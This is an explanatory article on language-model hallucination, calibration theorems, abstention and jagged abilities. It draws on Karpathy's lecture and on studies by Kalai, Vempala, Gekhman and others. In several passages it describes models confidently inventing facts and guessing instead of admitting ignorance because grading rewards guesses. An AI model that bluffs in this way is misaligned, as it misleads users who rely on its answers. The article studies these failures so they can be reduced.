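# Why language models hallucinate, misjudge themselves and have uneven abilities

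## What does it mean to speak of a language model's psychology?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models that their developers have trained further to answer questions and carry out requests. Users eventually encounter odd errors. An assistant may describe a person who does not exist, in the tone of an encyclopedia. It may name the wrong company when asked who built it. It may also solve a competition mathematics problem but fail to identify the larger of two decimals.

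Andrej Karpathy (2025), a founding member of OpenAI and former director of AI at Tesla, discussed all three problems in a lecture for a general audience, *Deep Dive into LLMs like ChatGPT*. He used "psychology" to mean the behaviour that emerges from how developers train the models. He attributed invented facts partly to training on example conversations in which every question gets a confident answer, and partly to models recalling their training data more vaguely than text supplied in the conversation. He said a model's description of itself is a statistical guess unless the developer has supplied the right answer. He explained uneven ability by noting that models do a limited amount of computation for each piece of text they write, process text in chunks rather than individual letters, count badly, and can be led to a wrong answer by an irrelevant association. He illustrated much of this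 with live demonstrations on a few models, which are enough to show that a failure occurs but usually not to establish its cause.

A person can study a language model's psychology, in the sense of its regular behaviour and the causes of that behaviour, without holding that the model experiences anything. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues, 2026) compares model errors with psychiatric symptoms and finds a similarity in observable behaviour, since patients and models both fill gaps and give coherent accounts. The mechanisms differ, because a patient who invents memories has a conscious mind whose monitoring has broken down, while a model computes probable continuations of text.

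### From a prompt to an answer

Karpathy used the example question "Who is Orson Kovacs?", with a name he made up. Before a model can process the question, software splits it into tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes, often a word or part of a word. GPT-4 has a vocabulary of 100,277 tokens. "Hello world" is two tokens and "ubiquitous" is three. In a chat, the software also inserts special tokens that mark where each speaker's turn starts and stops. The model receives a single sequence of tokens that ends where the assistant's reply should begin.

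This row sits in the context window, which is the text a model can use while producing its next token, including the prompt and its own output so far. The window also includes any hidden instructions from the developer, documents the user pastes and web search results.

The model then runs the row through a very large formula that also uses the model's weights, which are numbers set during training that stay fixed while the model answers. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion of them. The formula produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software samples one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the row, and repeats the whole calculation on the longer row until it draws a token that ends the turn.

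The model doesn't consult a source in this loop unless the developer has connected it to a search tool. Karpathy asked Falcon 7B, a small model from 2023, his question about Kovacs three times. It described Kovacs first as an American science fiction author, then as a character in a 1950s television show, then as a former minor league baseball player. The weights and prompt were the same each time, and only the random draw changed. A conversation doesn't change the weights, so each new conversation starts from scratch. Some products now keep facts about a user between conversations, but as de Boer and colleagues note, those facts are kept in an explicit store that the user controls.

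### What each stage of training adds

Pretraining is the first and by far the most expensive stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token of a very large body of text. FineWeb, for example, a public collection of filtered web pages from the company Hugging Face, contains 44 terabytes of text, or about 15 trillion tokens. The training program works through the entire collection, comparing the model's probabilities with the token that really comes next and adjusting the weights to make that token slightly more probable. The model learns grammar and style this way, as well as many facts, because facts help to predict text. It learns facts that appear often more reliably than facts that appear once.

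The result is a base model, which continues text. Given "What is 2+2?", it may not reply "4". Karpathy describes a base model continuing with philosophy instead, since a web page containing that question could well go on that way. He also gave the base version of Llama 3.1, whose training text stopped at the end of 2023, the opening of a passage about the 2024 American election. It produced plausible but false continuations. One had Mike Pence as Donald Trump's running mate against Hillary Clinton, and another included Ron DeSantis.

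Developers turn a pretrained model into an assistant by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on chosen examples or rewards. In the simplest form, they continue the same next-token training on a large set of example conversations. This takes hours, while pretraining takes months. For OpenAI's InstructGPT, in 2022, contractors wrote the prompts and the ideal replies, following written instructions to be helpful, truthful and harmless. Today other language models draft most such conversations, and people edit some of them. Karpathy advises reading an assistant's reply as an imitation of what a skilled contractor would have written under the company's instructions. Most of the model's knowledge still comes from pretraining. Fine-tuning changes its manner, so that it continues a conversation in which one party is a well-informed helper.

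Example conversations work less well for hard problems, because the person writing the solution does not know which steps are easy for the model and which are too big. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards avoids this problem because nobody has to write out the solution. The model attempts tasks that a program can check, such as a sum with a known result, and training strengthens whatever the successful attempts contained. The Chinese company DeepSeek described the method in its early 2025 paper on the model DeepSeek-R1. Although the reward depended only on whether the final answer was right, the model learned to write long workings in which it went back over steps, tried another approach and checked the result. Karpathy compares the stages of training to the parts of a textbook, with pretraining as the exposition, example conversations as the worked examples and reinforcement learning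 as the exercises at the end of the chapter.

No program can check whether a joke is funny or a summary is good, so developers have people rank a modest number of outputs, train a second network to imitate the rankings, and use that network for scoring. This signal is weaker than a program's check because the score comes from a simulation of human preference.

### Names for the failures

A hallucination is a fluent statement by a model that is false or unsupported by the source it was given. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three popular assistants what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund on the New York Stock Exchange, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". One real answer is the Production Guild of Great Britain.

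That definition combines two faults, an error of fact and a departure from a supplied text, and one can occur without the other. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives the example of a user who pastes in a document that lists Google's founding year as 2001. Asked about the document, the assistant answers 1998, which is factually correct but unfaithful to the text. This would be the wrong kind of answer for someone who wants a summary of a contract, even if it were accurate.

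*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for hallucination, also compares a model's answers with its training text. In its example, an assistant whose training text ends in September 2023 is asked late in 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics, and it names Tokyo. This is false, since Paris had hosted the Games that summer, but *HalluLens* does not class it as a hallucination because it agrees with the training text. It does class an answer as a hallucination when an assistant describes the stock of Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist.

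The stricter usage has some merit because it separates a model that is out of date from one that makes things up, and the remedies differ. More "I don't know" answers will reduce invention but add no knowledge, which current documents can supply. The stricter usage is hard to apply, however, because outsiders can seldom inspect the training text, and *HalluLens* itself has to assume that Wikipedia is in it. To a user, "Tokyo" is wrong whatever the cause. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that the choice of definition also shapes what a benchmark measures. Hallucination rates from two benchmarks may therefore not be comparable.

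Some clinicians dislike the word "hallucination" because in psychiatry it means a perception without a stimulus, and a language model perceives nothing. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, prefer "confabulation", the psychiatric term for false memories that a patient produces without intending to deceive. A model confabulates when it fills a gap in its knowledge, or in its access to its own workings, with an invented account and doesn't signal the gap. For example, when Karpathy asked Falcon 7B who built it, it named OpenAI, although it comes from a research institute in Abu Dhabi.

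*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* defines confabulation more narrowly, as an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes names the right variant of the protein KRAS and sometimes a wrong one, even with identical instructions. A model that repeats a popular misconception every time has a different fault, which comes from its training data. Asking the same question several times will expose arbitrary answers but not consistent errors.

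Abstention is declining to answer. When Karpathy put the Kovacs question to ChatGPT with its search tool off, it replied that no well-known figure has that name and that he might be thinking of the comedian Ernie Kovacs. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of this behaviour, also counts a response as abstention if it points out a fault in the question, but not if it answers the question as written without any caveat. Asking a model to abstain does not guarantee that it will. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. Three attempts produced three different dates, all wrong. The survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) also describes partial abstention, where a model declines and then guesses anyway. It counts refusals on grounds of possible harm as abstention too, so an abstention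 rate alone may not show how often a model declined because it didn't know the answer.

A model is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence should be right. *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* illustrates this with a weather forecaster. It should rain on 30% of the days for which the forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain. A model can be well calibrated and still know very little. For example, a model that gives every day of the year an equal chance of being a stranger's birthday is about as well calibrated as it could be, but any date it names will almost certainly be wrong.

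Jaggedness is unevenness in a model's abilities compared with the human pattern of strong and weak skills. Karpathy's example, from models current in early 2025, is a system that handles olympiad mathematics but ranks 9.11 above 9.9. A person who can do olympiad problems can compare decimals, and we rely on inferences like that whenever we judge someone's competence from a sample of their work. Such inferences may fail for a model. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) describes another kind of unevenness, in which a larger model, or more computation spent on reasoning, sometimes gives a worse result. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) measured models' abilities and found memory for general knowledge and language among the strongest, and planning and object permanence (keeping track of things that are out of sight)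 among the weakest.

### What a mental model is for

A mental model is a simplified picture of how something works, which a person uses to predict what it will do. With a language model, the most important thing to predict is when it will fail. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes how a system can answer one prompt correctly and make a confident error on a similar-looking one, and how a small change in phrasing or formatting can flip the result. Someone about to rely on an answer therefore needs a forecast for that particular prompt, which average accuracy does not provide.

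The way to test a mental model is therefore to use it to predict cases that its author had not seen, since explaining known failures is too easy. In the simplest version of the imitation account, an assistant will invent a biography for any made-up name because the example conversations answer every "Who is...?" question confidently. Falcon 7B fits this account, but ChatGPT does not, because it declined to answer. Karpathy's fuller account explains both results, because developers now find questions that a model repeatedly gets wrong and add conversations in which the right reply to them is "I don't know". This is plausible, but neither result adds support for an account that already includes both. A proper test would take two copies of one model, fine-tune only one of them on such conversations, and record a prediction for each before trying names that nobody has used. *HalluLens* generates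 new questions for every run to keep them from leaking into training data, and the same method would work here.

The forecasts have to include successes, since an account that predicts failure everywhere will correctly predict every failure but be useless. They should also be more accurate than a baseline that uses only the model's average error rate on that kind of task. And they need to specify the kind of training they apply to, or a rule learned from a 2023 model will become outdated without anyone noticing. The same requirements apply to broader accounts of the model as a ghost, a simulated character or a cultural technology.

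The decimal example shows how hard it can be to find a decisive case. Karpathy reports that researchers found activity associated with Bible verses inside a model as it compared 9.11 with 9.9, and in a Bible, verse 9:11 comes after 9:9. If this association causes the model to judge 9.11 larger, the model should also put 3.16 above 3.9, and should have no trouble with 3.5 and 3.9, where verse order and numerical order agree. But a model that treats the digits after the point as whole numbers would make the same mistakes. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher would have to suppress the verse-related activity and see whether the error goes away.

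## Why does a model trained on text state facts it never learned?

Base models invent facts before any fine-tuning, so the confident example conversations that Karpathy partly blamed for invented facts cannot be the whole explanation. Errors and outdated claims in the training text explain some of this. But Kalai and Vempala (2023) showed in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a base model that predicts text well should state some falsehoods even if every sentence in its training text is true and the world never changes.

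### Facts that follow no pattern

Kalai and Vempala's argument is about arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts. Their example is a post reporting that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday. A model trained on text without that post cannot derive that fact. By contrast, the fact that 572 is less than 120,523 is systematic, because a model can learn the rule for comparing numbers and apply it to a pair that isn't in its training text. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to get systematic facts wrong.

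Pretraining rewards prediction, and a model that predicts posts about lunch well spreads its probability over many possible continuations. After "tuna" it gives some probability to "sandwich" and some to "salad", and it does the same for the restaurant and the day. This is useful on a phone keyboard, where the user picks the right word. But when software samples from the same probabilities to write a whole post, it describes one specific lunch, and almost none of the lunches someone could describe ever happened.

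To turn this into a theorem, Kalai and Vempala defined calibration for programs that generate statements. A model is calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability, say one in a million each, have that same average probability in the source of its training text. The model can give the same probability to a thousand possible lunches, only one of which happened, as long as the average is correct. The definition applies to pieces of information rather than tokens because one fact can be worded in many ways. Old trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it, are calibrated word by word but mostly produce gibberish, so they seldom state a plausible falsehood.

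They also needed to know how much of the source consists of facts missing from the training text. Nobody can count these facts directly, but Alan Turing devised a way to estimate their share, which I. J. Good published in 1953. The Good-Turing estimate is the number of facts that appear exactly once in a sample, divided by the size of the sample. It works because, when one document is removed from the sample, its fact is missing from the rest exactly when that fact appears once in the full sample. The estimate is therefore the share of documents whose fact appears in no other document, which is a reasonable forecast of the chance that the next document will contain a new fact.

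For example, suppose a sample contains ten birthday notices, of which five are for Albert Einstein, three are for Marie Curie, and one each is for two other people. The estimate is the number of people who appear only once divided by the number of notices, or 2/10, so about 20% of further notices should be for someone new. Ten notices are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the error shrinks as the sample grows.

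Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts ÷ number of possible hallucinations) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents, and miscalibration measures how far the model departs from the definition above, on a scale from 0 to 1. The third term is tiny for topics like lunches, because false statements vastly outnumber true ones. The last term is tiny for any modern training set. So for a well-calibrated model, the hallucination rate is roughly at least the share of facts that appear only once in the training data.

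If 20% of the source consists of facts missing from the training text, a calibrated model has to give about 20% of its total probability to statements it has not seen. Nearly all of these statements are false, and nothing in the training text distinguishes the true ones, so nearly all of that 20% goes to falsehoods. No general lower bound on the hallucination rate can be much higher, because Kalai and Vempala describe a calibrated model whose rate is no higher than the share of facts seen once. That model repeats training facts most of the time and otherwise picks an unseen statement at random.

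The bound depends on the kind of fact. If half of all lunch posts report something that appears only once, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it describes. It should invent far fewer references to published articles, because bibliographies, CVs and indexes repeat them. Yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations, and one court fined lawyers $5,000 for filing made-up precedents. Kalai and Vempala's theorem does not explain these cases, but they suggest that models may invent references because their weights have limited storage capacity.

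### From generating statements to judging them

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues give a more general argument that also covers prompts and "I don't know" answers. They start from a different task, classifying a statement as valid or invalid, and show that a model that would do badly at this task must also generate errors.

Let V be the set of valid plausible texts and E the set of plausible errors. The test for the classifier is half valid texts, drawn from the same distribution as the training text, and half errors, picked at random from E with equal chances. Any language model can serve as the classifier, because it assigns a probability to every text. The rule is to accept a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and to reject it otherwise. The theorem then relates the rate of mistakes on this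 test, err_iiv ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), to err, the probability that a text generated by the model is an error:

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is the ratio of valid texts to errors. It is small for birthdays, where each person has two valid answers (the right date and "I don't know") and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, is a form of miscalibration, the gap between the total probability the model gives to the accepted texts and the total the training distribution gives them.

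The 2 appears because each kind of classifier mistake adds its full rate to the generation error but only half its rate to the test error, since it can occur in only half of the test examples. Suppose first that the classifier wrongly accepts 10% of all errors. The model gives each of these a probability above 1/|E|, so it generates them more than 10% of the time. Now suppose that the classifier also wrongly rejects valid texts that make up 10% of the training distribution. The texts it accepts then make up the other 90% and, leaving δ aside, 90% of the model's output. The remaining 10% of the output must be rejected texts. Very little of it can be valid, since there are at most |V| rejected valid texts, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|, so nearly all of it consists of additional errors.

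The bound would mean little if δ could be large, but pretraining tends to make it small. Pretraining minimises a loss that falls as the model gives more probability to the real text. If the model gave the accepted texts too little probability in total, multiplying their probabilities by a number slightly above 1, then rescaling all probabilities to add up to 1, would lower the loss. If it gave them too much, a number slightly below 1 would do the same. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the size of the slope of the loss under this adjustment, so δ is zero at a minimum of the loss, provided the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment. This fits OpenAI's finding that the GPT-4 base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and became less so after reinforcement learning. However, Kalai and Vempala caution that calibration on a multiple-choice test is not the same property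 as the one in their theorem.

The theorem doesn't assume that models produce one token at a time, although this is another common explanation for hallucination. On that explanation, a model that has written "Adam Kalai was born on" has to continue with a date, even if it never learned the right one. Kalai and colleagues point out that people also speak one word at a time, and that any probability distribution over whole texts can be rewritten as a series of next-word probabilities. A system that produced whole documents at once would still be subject to the bound, though generating in sequence may add errors because of limits on computation.

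### The birthday example

Kalai and colleagues illustrate the result with birthdays. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The 20% is a share of training examples, not of people.

Suppose the training text contains 100 million birthday statements, and 20 million of them are about people whose birthday appears nowhere else in it. By the Good-Turing estimate, about 20% of further questions from the same source will be about people whose birthday is missing from the text. For these people, the classifier can't distinguish the true date from a random wrong one, so it will be wrong about half the time. Half of 20% makes err_iiv about 10%, and doubling this gives 20%.

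The precise theorem subtracts some further terms. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the share of training examples whose fact appears once, N is the number of training examples, and |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to a question, here 364. (Where this number varies between questions, the theorem uses the smallest.) With 100 million statements, the second term is about 0.5 percentage points and the third about 1.5, which leaves a guaranteed error rate of about 18%, minus δ. With only one million statements and the same 20% share, the third term grows to almost 12 points and the guarantee falls below 8%. "At least 20%" is therefore a rounded version of the theorem that holds for very large training sets. In the other direction, Kalai and colleagues prove that some calibrated model does about as well as the bound allows. With 100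 million statements its error rate is at most about 20.1%.

The theorem predicts errors about people whose birthdays never appeared in the training data. The birthdays that appeared once are used only to estimate how often such people come up, and the theorem allows the model to recall all of those birthdays. A real model may also fail to recall some of them, and those errors would add to the predicted ones.

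The calculation assumes that every birthday in the training text is correct and that there is only one way to write each date. It also assumes that birthdays are independent of each other and equally likely to fall on any day, so a name gives no clue to the date, and that the model is a base model with a small δ. Finally, it assumes that the questions come from the same distribution as the training text, so people who are mentioned often are also asked about often. This last assumption is the least realistic. Kalai and colleagues say that the error rate may be even higher when it fails. That is true if users ask about obscure people, but users who mostly ask about celebrities would see fewer errors. Kalai and Vempala also concede that the complications of real text, such as several facts in one document, might make the minimum rate lower than in their idealised setting.

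### Tests of the prediction

Everyday experience fits the idea that models are better at common facts. According to Kalai and colleagues, large models seldom get Einstein's birthday or the title of his dissertation wrong. When they asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's dissertation, they got three different titles and three different years, all wrong. But Einstein and Kalai differ in more than how often facts about them are repeated. Isolating the effect of repetition requires an experiment that controls how often each fact appears in the training data.

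In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) experimented with bigram models, simple models that predict each item from the one before it. Each fact was a row of six items from the film database IMDb: an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year. They trained each model on 10,000 rows, had it generate 10,000 more, and counted how many of those were false. By changing how often facts were repeated, they varied the share of facts seen only once from 0% to 100%. As that share increased, the hallucination rate rose in a roughly straight line from about 0% to about 50%.

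The hallucination rate rose with the share of facts seen once, as predicted, but only half as steeply as that share alone would imply. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose. A calibrated model trained entirely on facts seen once would produce almost only new rows, whereas a bigram model probably repeats many rows from its training data. Miao and Kearns found that the exact relationship varied a lot with the model and the data, so they treat the theorem as a guide to which quantities matter, not as a formula for the hallucination rate.

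They also fine-tuned large language models on short biographies, and again found more hallucination when more facts appeared only once. They then repeated a small part of the training examples, which changed the miscalibration but kept the share of facts seen once the same. Repeating as little as 5% of the examples cut hallucination by up to 40% without reducing accuracy, and the reduction was statistically significant in six of the eight set-ups. I find this more persuasive than the correlation because it directly changes miscalibration, the other quantity in the bound. It also raises a doubt about the usual practice of removing duplicates from training text.

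Miao and Kearns controlled the frequency of facts in experiments with small bigram models and fine-tuning, which is still far from testing a commercial model or pretraining a large one on web text. Kalai and Vempala had warned that their kind of calibration may be impractical to compute for large models, so the theorem is easier to test on artificial data. The article by Miao and Kearns also lists two reviewers whose initials and institutions match those of Kalai and Vempala, so an independent replication would be useful. Others already use the theorem for forecasting. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) builds on it to study scientific discovery, on the grounds that simple counts from the training data can be used to estimate hallucination rates if the model is well enough calibrated.

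### Is hallucination inevitable?

A model can avoid all of these errors by not answering, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. Their example is a database of questions and answers combined with a calculator. It can give the chemical symbol for gold and the sum of 3 and 8, and it replies "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system predicts text very badly, because people who write about birthdays and lunches usually state them. In the terms of the theorem, a model that makes no errors must have a large δ wherever valid and invalid statements are hard to tell apart. The theorem therefore applies to base models, and later training can give up calibration to reduce errors. Assistants still guess after that training, which Kalai and colleagues attribute to grading that rewards guesses.

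In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) asked whether a model can avoid hallucinating by giving up calibration. They define a model's innovation as the probability it gives to statements that do not appear in its training data. Under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, they prove that a model that innovates will, with high probability, also hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. Conversely, if all the training statements are true, a model that only repeats them can't say anything false.

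Das and Srivastava's result also implies that more data alone will not end hallucination as long as the model keeps innovating. One version of Kalai and Vempala's theorem, which makes weaker assumptions, had left that possibility open. Its bound contains a term that grows with the size of the training text, so for a large enough text the bound no longer guarantees any hallucination. Das and Srivastava's bound avoids that term without adding the stronger assumption.

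This is consistent with the claim that models can avoid hallucinating by abstaining. If "I don't know" is among the training statements, a model that repeats training statements and otherwise abstains never produces a new statement. But nobody wants such a model, because useful answers are often new sentences. In this framework, a statement is a fact only if it can occur in the source of the training text. A model trained on a sample of Wikipedia therefore hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even if the statement is true. The proof also assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be facts, which is about right for a stranger's birthday but clearly wrong for arithmetic.

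*Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) uses a diagonal argument to support its claim that every computable model must hallucinate. It puts all the models in one list and all the possible questions in another. It then defines the correct answer to the first question as something the first model does not output, the correct answer to the second as something neither of the first two models outputs, and so on. The tenth model, for example, is wrong about the tenth question and every later one, so every model is wrong about infinitely many questions.

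The argument is valid, but it defines hallucination differently. According to *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025), the argument counts any inconsistency between a model and a computable function that gives the true answers. By that definition, "I don't know" is itself a hallucination whenever the function gives some other answer. The difference in definitions explains how Kalai and colleagues can say that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer, and also that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain. Both sides accept that no model can answer everything, but they disagree about whether to call an honest refusal a hallucination. I think Kalai and colleagues' definition is more helpful, because "I don't know" does not mislead the user.

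The diagonal argument also doesn't establish how often the errors occur. It constructs a set of truths so that every model on the list makes errors, and even infinitely many questions can be a negligible share of what people ask. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes this objection on the grounds that computers are useful even though there are infinitely many functions that no computer can compute. Kalai and Vempala's theorem is more informative here because it gives a rate and ties it to something measurable in the training text.

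Hallucination rates can also be studied in a setting where an algorithm sees only valid strings from an unknown language and must produce new valid ones. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) proves that the lowest achievable rate depends entirely on which languages are possible. For any rate above zero, up to 100%, there is a collection of languages for which that rate is the lowest achievable. In the worst collection, an adversary can choose the examples so that the algorithm never produces a correct new string. These collections are built to be difficult, so the result shows what can happen in principle, not what to expect of English.

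The birthday theorem covers only facts without a learnable pattern, but models also make mistakes where there is one. The more general bound applies to some of these. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model completing "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence with "He". The model uses only the last two words, so it has the same input, "out of", in both cases and can't tell whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. It will be wrong at least half of the time on average. The pattern is simple, but a trigram model can't represent it. A better model removes this error, but it still can't supply a birthday that is missing from the text.

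A learner can sometimes reduce its own hallucinations when there is a pattern to learn. *PAC Learning to Sample* (2026) describes a procedure that starts with a guess covering the valid strings and a great many invalid ones. Because valid strings are a small part of the guess, a few strings drawn from it at random are very likely all invalid, and the learner can use them as negative examples without anyone labelling them. It then makes a narrower guess and repeats the process, removing at least a fixed fraction of what was left each round. This requires a class of languages that a program can learn from positive and negative examples, so it would not help with facts that follow no pattern, such as what someone ate for lunch.

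A practical model has to deal with both kinds of facts. Kalai and Vempala compare a made-up book title with the inequality 17 < 124,398. Possibly nobody has written either one before, but the inequality is true and the title is a fabrication. People know that they can make up inequalities like this but not book titles. Kalai and Vempala thought language models could conceivably represent the same distinction, because earlier experiments had found signs that a statement was a hallucination, both inside models and in their answers to follow-up questions.

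## Why does an assistant answer when it could say that it does not know?

A base model has to invent some facts to predict text well. Developers train assistants to say "I don't know" instead, yet assistants still guess. Researchers blame the confident tone of the example conversations, the facts in those conversations that the model never learned, and tests that give no credit for admitting ignorance. All three explanations could be right, but each has a different remedy, and how well each remedy works gives some idea of how much its cause contributes.

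### Copying the tone of the examples

According to Karpathy, the model imitates example conversations in which questions like "Who is this person?" always get a confident reply. The contractor who wrote the reply knew the answer or could look it up, but the model is trained only on the question and the reply, so it learns to answer just as confidently when asked about Orson Kovats, a made-up person.

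If this is right, a model should learn to abstain only on the kinds of questions where its examples show abstention. *AbstentionBench* offers some evidence. It gave questions that don't deserve a direct answer to copies of the Tülu 3 models released after each stage of training. Fine-tuning on example conversations, and then on human preferences, made the models abstain more often on most kinds of these questions. The exception was questions that leave out something essential. For instance, an owner asks how much prednisone to give a dog when the vet prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. On these questions, abstention fell sharply as soon as the models were trained on the example conversations. The imitation account predicts that those conversations include few questions with missing information. *AbstentionBench* suggests that this may be so, but did not test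 it.

A 2024 study by Kang and colleagues gives more direct evidence. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) summarises its finding that a fine-tuned model responds to a question it can't answer with the kind of response found in its training examples for other questions it couldn't answer. On this evidence, the training responses to questions beyond the model's knowledge are what matter, and confident answers to easy questions may do little harm.

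### Training on facts the model does not know

Gekhman and colleagues tested this distinction with a base model from Google, PaLM 2-S, and short factual questions such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. To measure what the model already knew, they first asked it each question with ten different prompts, collecting one answer without random sampling and 16 with it for each prompt. For 36% of the facts, none of the 170 answers was right, and they classed these facts as unknown. Another 24% were "highly known", meaning that the answer without random sampling was right with all ten prompts.

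Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned copies of the model on sets of questions and correct answers. The sets were the same size but contained different shares of facts the model did not already know. The test questions asked about facts that were not in these sets, so the model had to rely on what it had learned in pretraining. The researchers could therefore treat a drop in accuracy as a rise in hallucination.

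The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on new questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. At that point the unknown examples were harmless, and removing them from the set made almost no difference. After 50 passes the model had memorised everything, and its accuracy was lower the more unknown facts the set contained. A simple formula fitted the results well:

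accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

Here K is the number of known examples the model has learned, divided by the size of the set, and U is the same fraction for unknown examples. If half of the set is unknown, learning that half should lower accuracy by about 4 percentage points. For such a set, measured accuracy fell from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% at the end of training.

Training on unknown facts also made the model worse at recalling facts it had known well. After 50 passes on only unknown facts, it got 55.8% of the highly known test questions right, compared with 98.4% for a copy trained on highly known facts. The harm spread across subjects. For example, learning the locations of unfamiliar places made the model worse at naming founders. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that the model probably learns a general habit of giving answers that its knowledge doesn't support.

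Another possible mechanism is that newly learned answers become more probable even in irrelevant contexts, an effect reported in earlier work that *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes. In that case the model would be overusing particular names, without any general habit of inventing answers. The paper also notes that most earlier studies mixed different types of knowledge during training, which makes such effects hard to separate. Checking whether the wrong answers come from the fine-tuning set could help tell the mechanisms apart.

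This account probably explains less everyday guessing than the size of the damage suggests. Gekhman and colleagues used one model and short answers, and stopping training at the right moment avoids most of the harm, although a mixture of many tasks may have no single right moment. Removing the unknown facts doesn't teach a model to abstain. The copy trained only on highly known facts kept its existing knowledge but got just 0.6% of the unknown test questions right, and none of its training examples had shown it how to decline.

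### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues compare language models to students who guess in exams. Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, giving it earns 0.6 points on average, while abstaining earns 0. Even a guess at a stranger's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average. Abstaining is therefore never the best choice, however unlikely the answer is to be right. If two models have the same knowledge, the one that guesses when unsure will rank higher than the one that abstains.

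Their remedy is to put a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions for each question. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points, a correct answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. For a model with confidence p, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive when p is above t and negative when p is below it, so the model does best by following the instruction. For a model that is 60% sure:

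| Threshold t | Penalty for a mistake | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary marking) | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3.0 | Abstain |

(Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but their formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 belongs to a threshold of two thirds.)

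Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and the American SAT once used them. Kalai and colleagues add that the test should state the threshold, meaning how confident a model should be before it answers. A single model could then do best at every threshold by adjusting how readily it answers. Without a stated threshold, a model that rarely abstains wins under a small penalty and a cautious one under a large penalty, and developers have no agreed target.

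They also want the penalties added to the tests that developers already compete on. They examined ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and SWE-bench (repairs to real software), and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations. A new hallucination test would do little to change this, because a model that abstains would still score lower on those nine benchmarks than one that guesses.

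The arithmetic is correct, but it only shows the best strategy for a test-taker. A leaderboard affects a model through its developers, who may also care about other things, and Kalai and colleagues did not measure how strongly it influences them. Grading affects a model much more directly in reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, where a right-or-wrong mark can itself be the training signal. If the grading account is correct, this kind of training should make models abstain less.

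### Does reasoning training make models abstain less?

Tülu 3 mostly abstained more often as it went through the earlier stages of fine-tuning. *AbstentionBench* found that it then abstained less often when its developers applied reinforcement learning on mathematics and on instructions that a program can check.

The benchmark's researchers also compared two reasoning models with the ordinary assistants they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They abstained less even in mathematics and science, where their training had improved their accuracy. Some of the test problems came from standard benchmarks, with everything removed except the final question. The reasoning models often invented the missing information and solved the resulting problem. When the researchers let one of them, s1.1, write up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning instead of 512, its accuracy rose,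 but it abstained only as often as before on one set of problems and less often on another.

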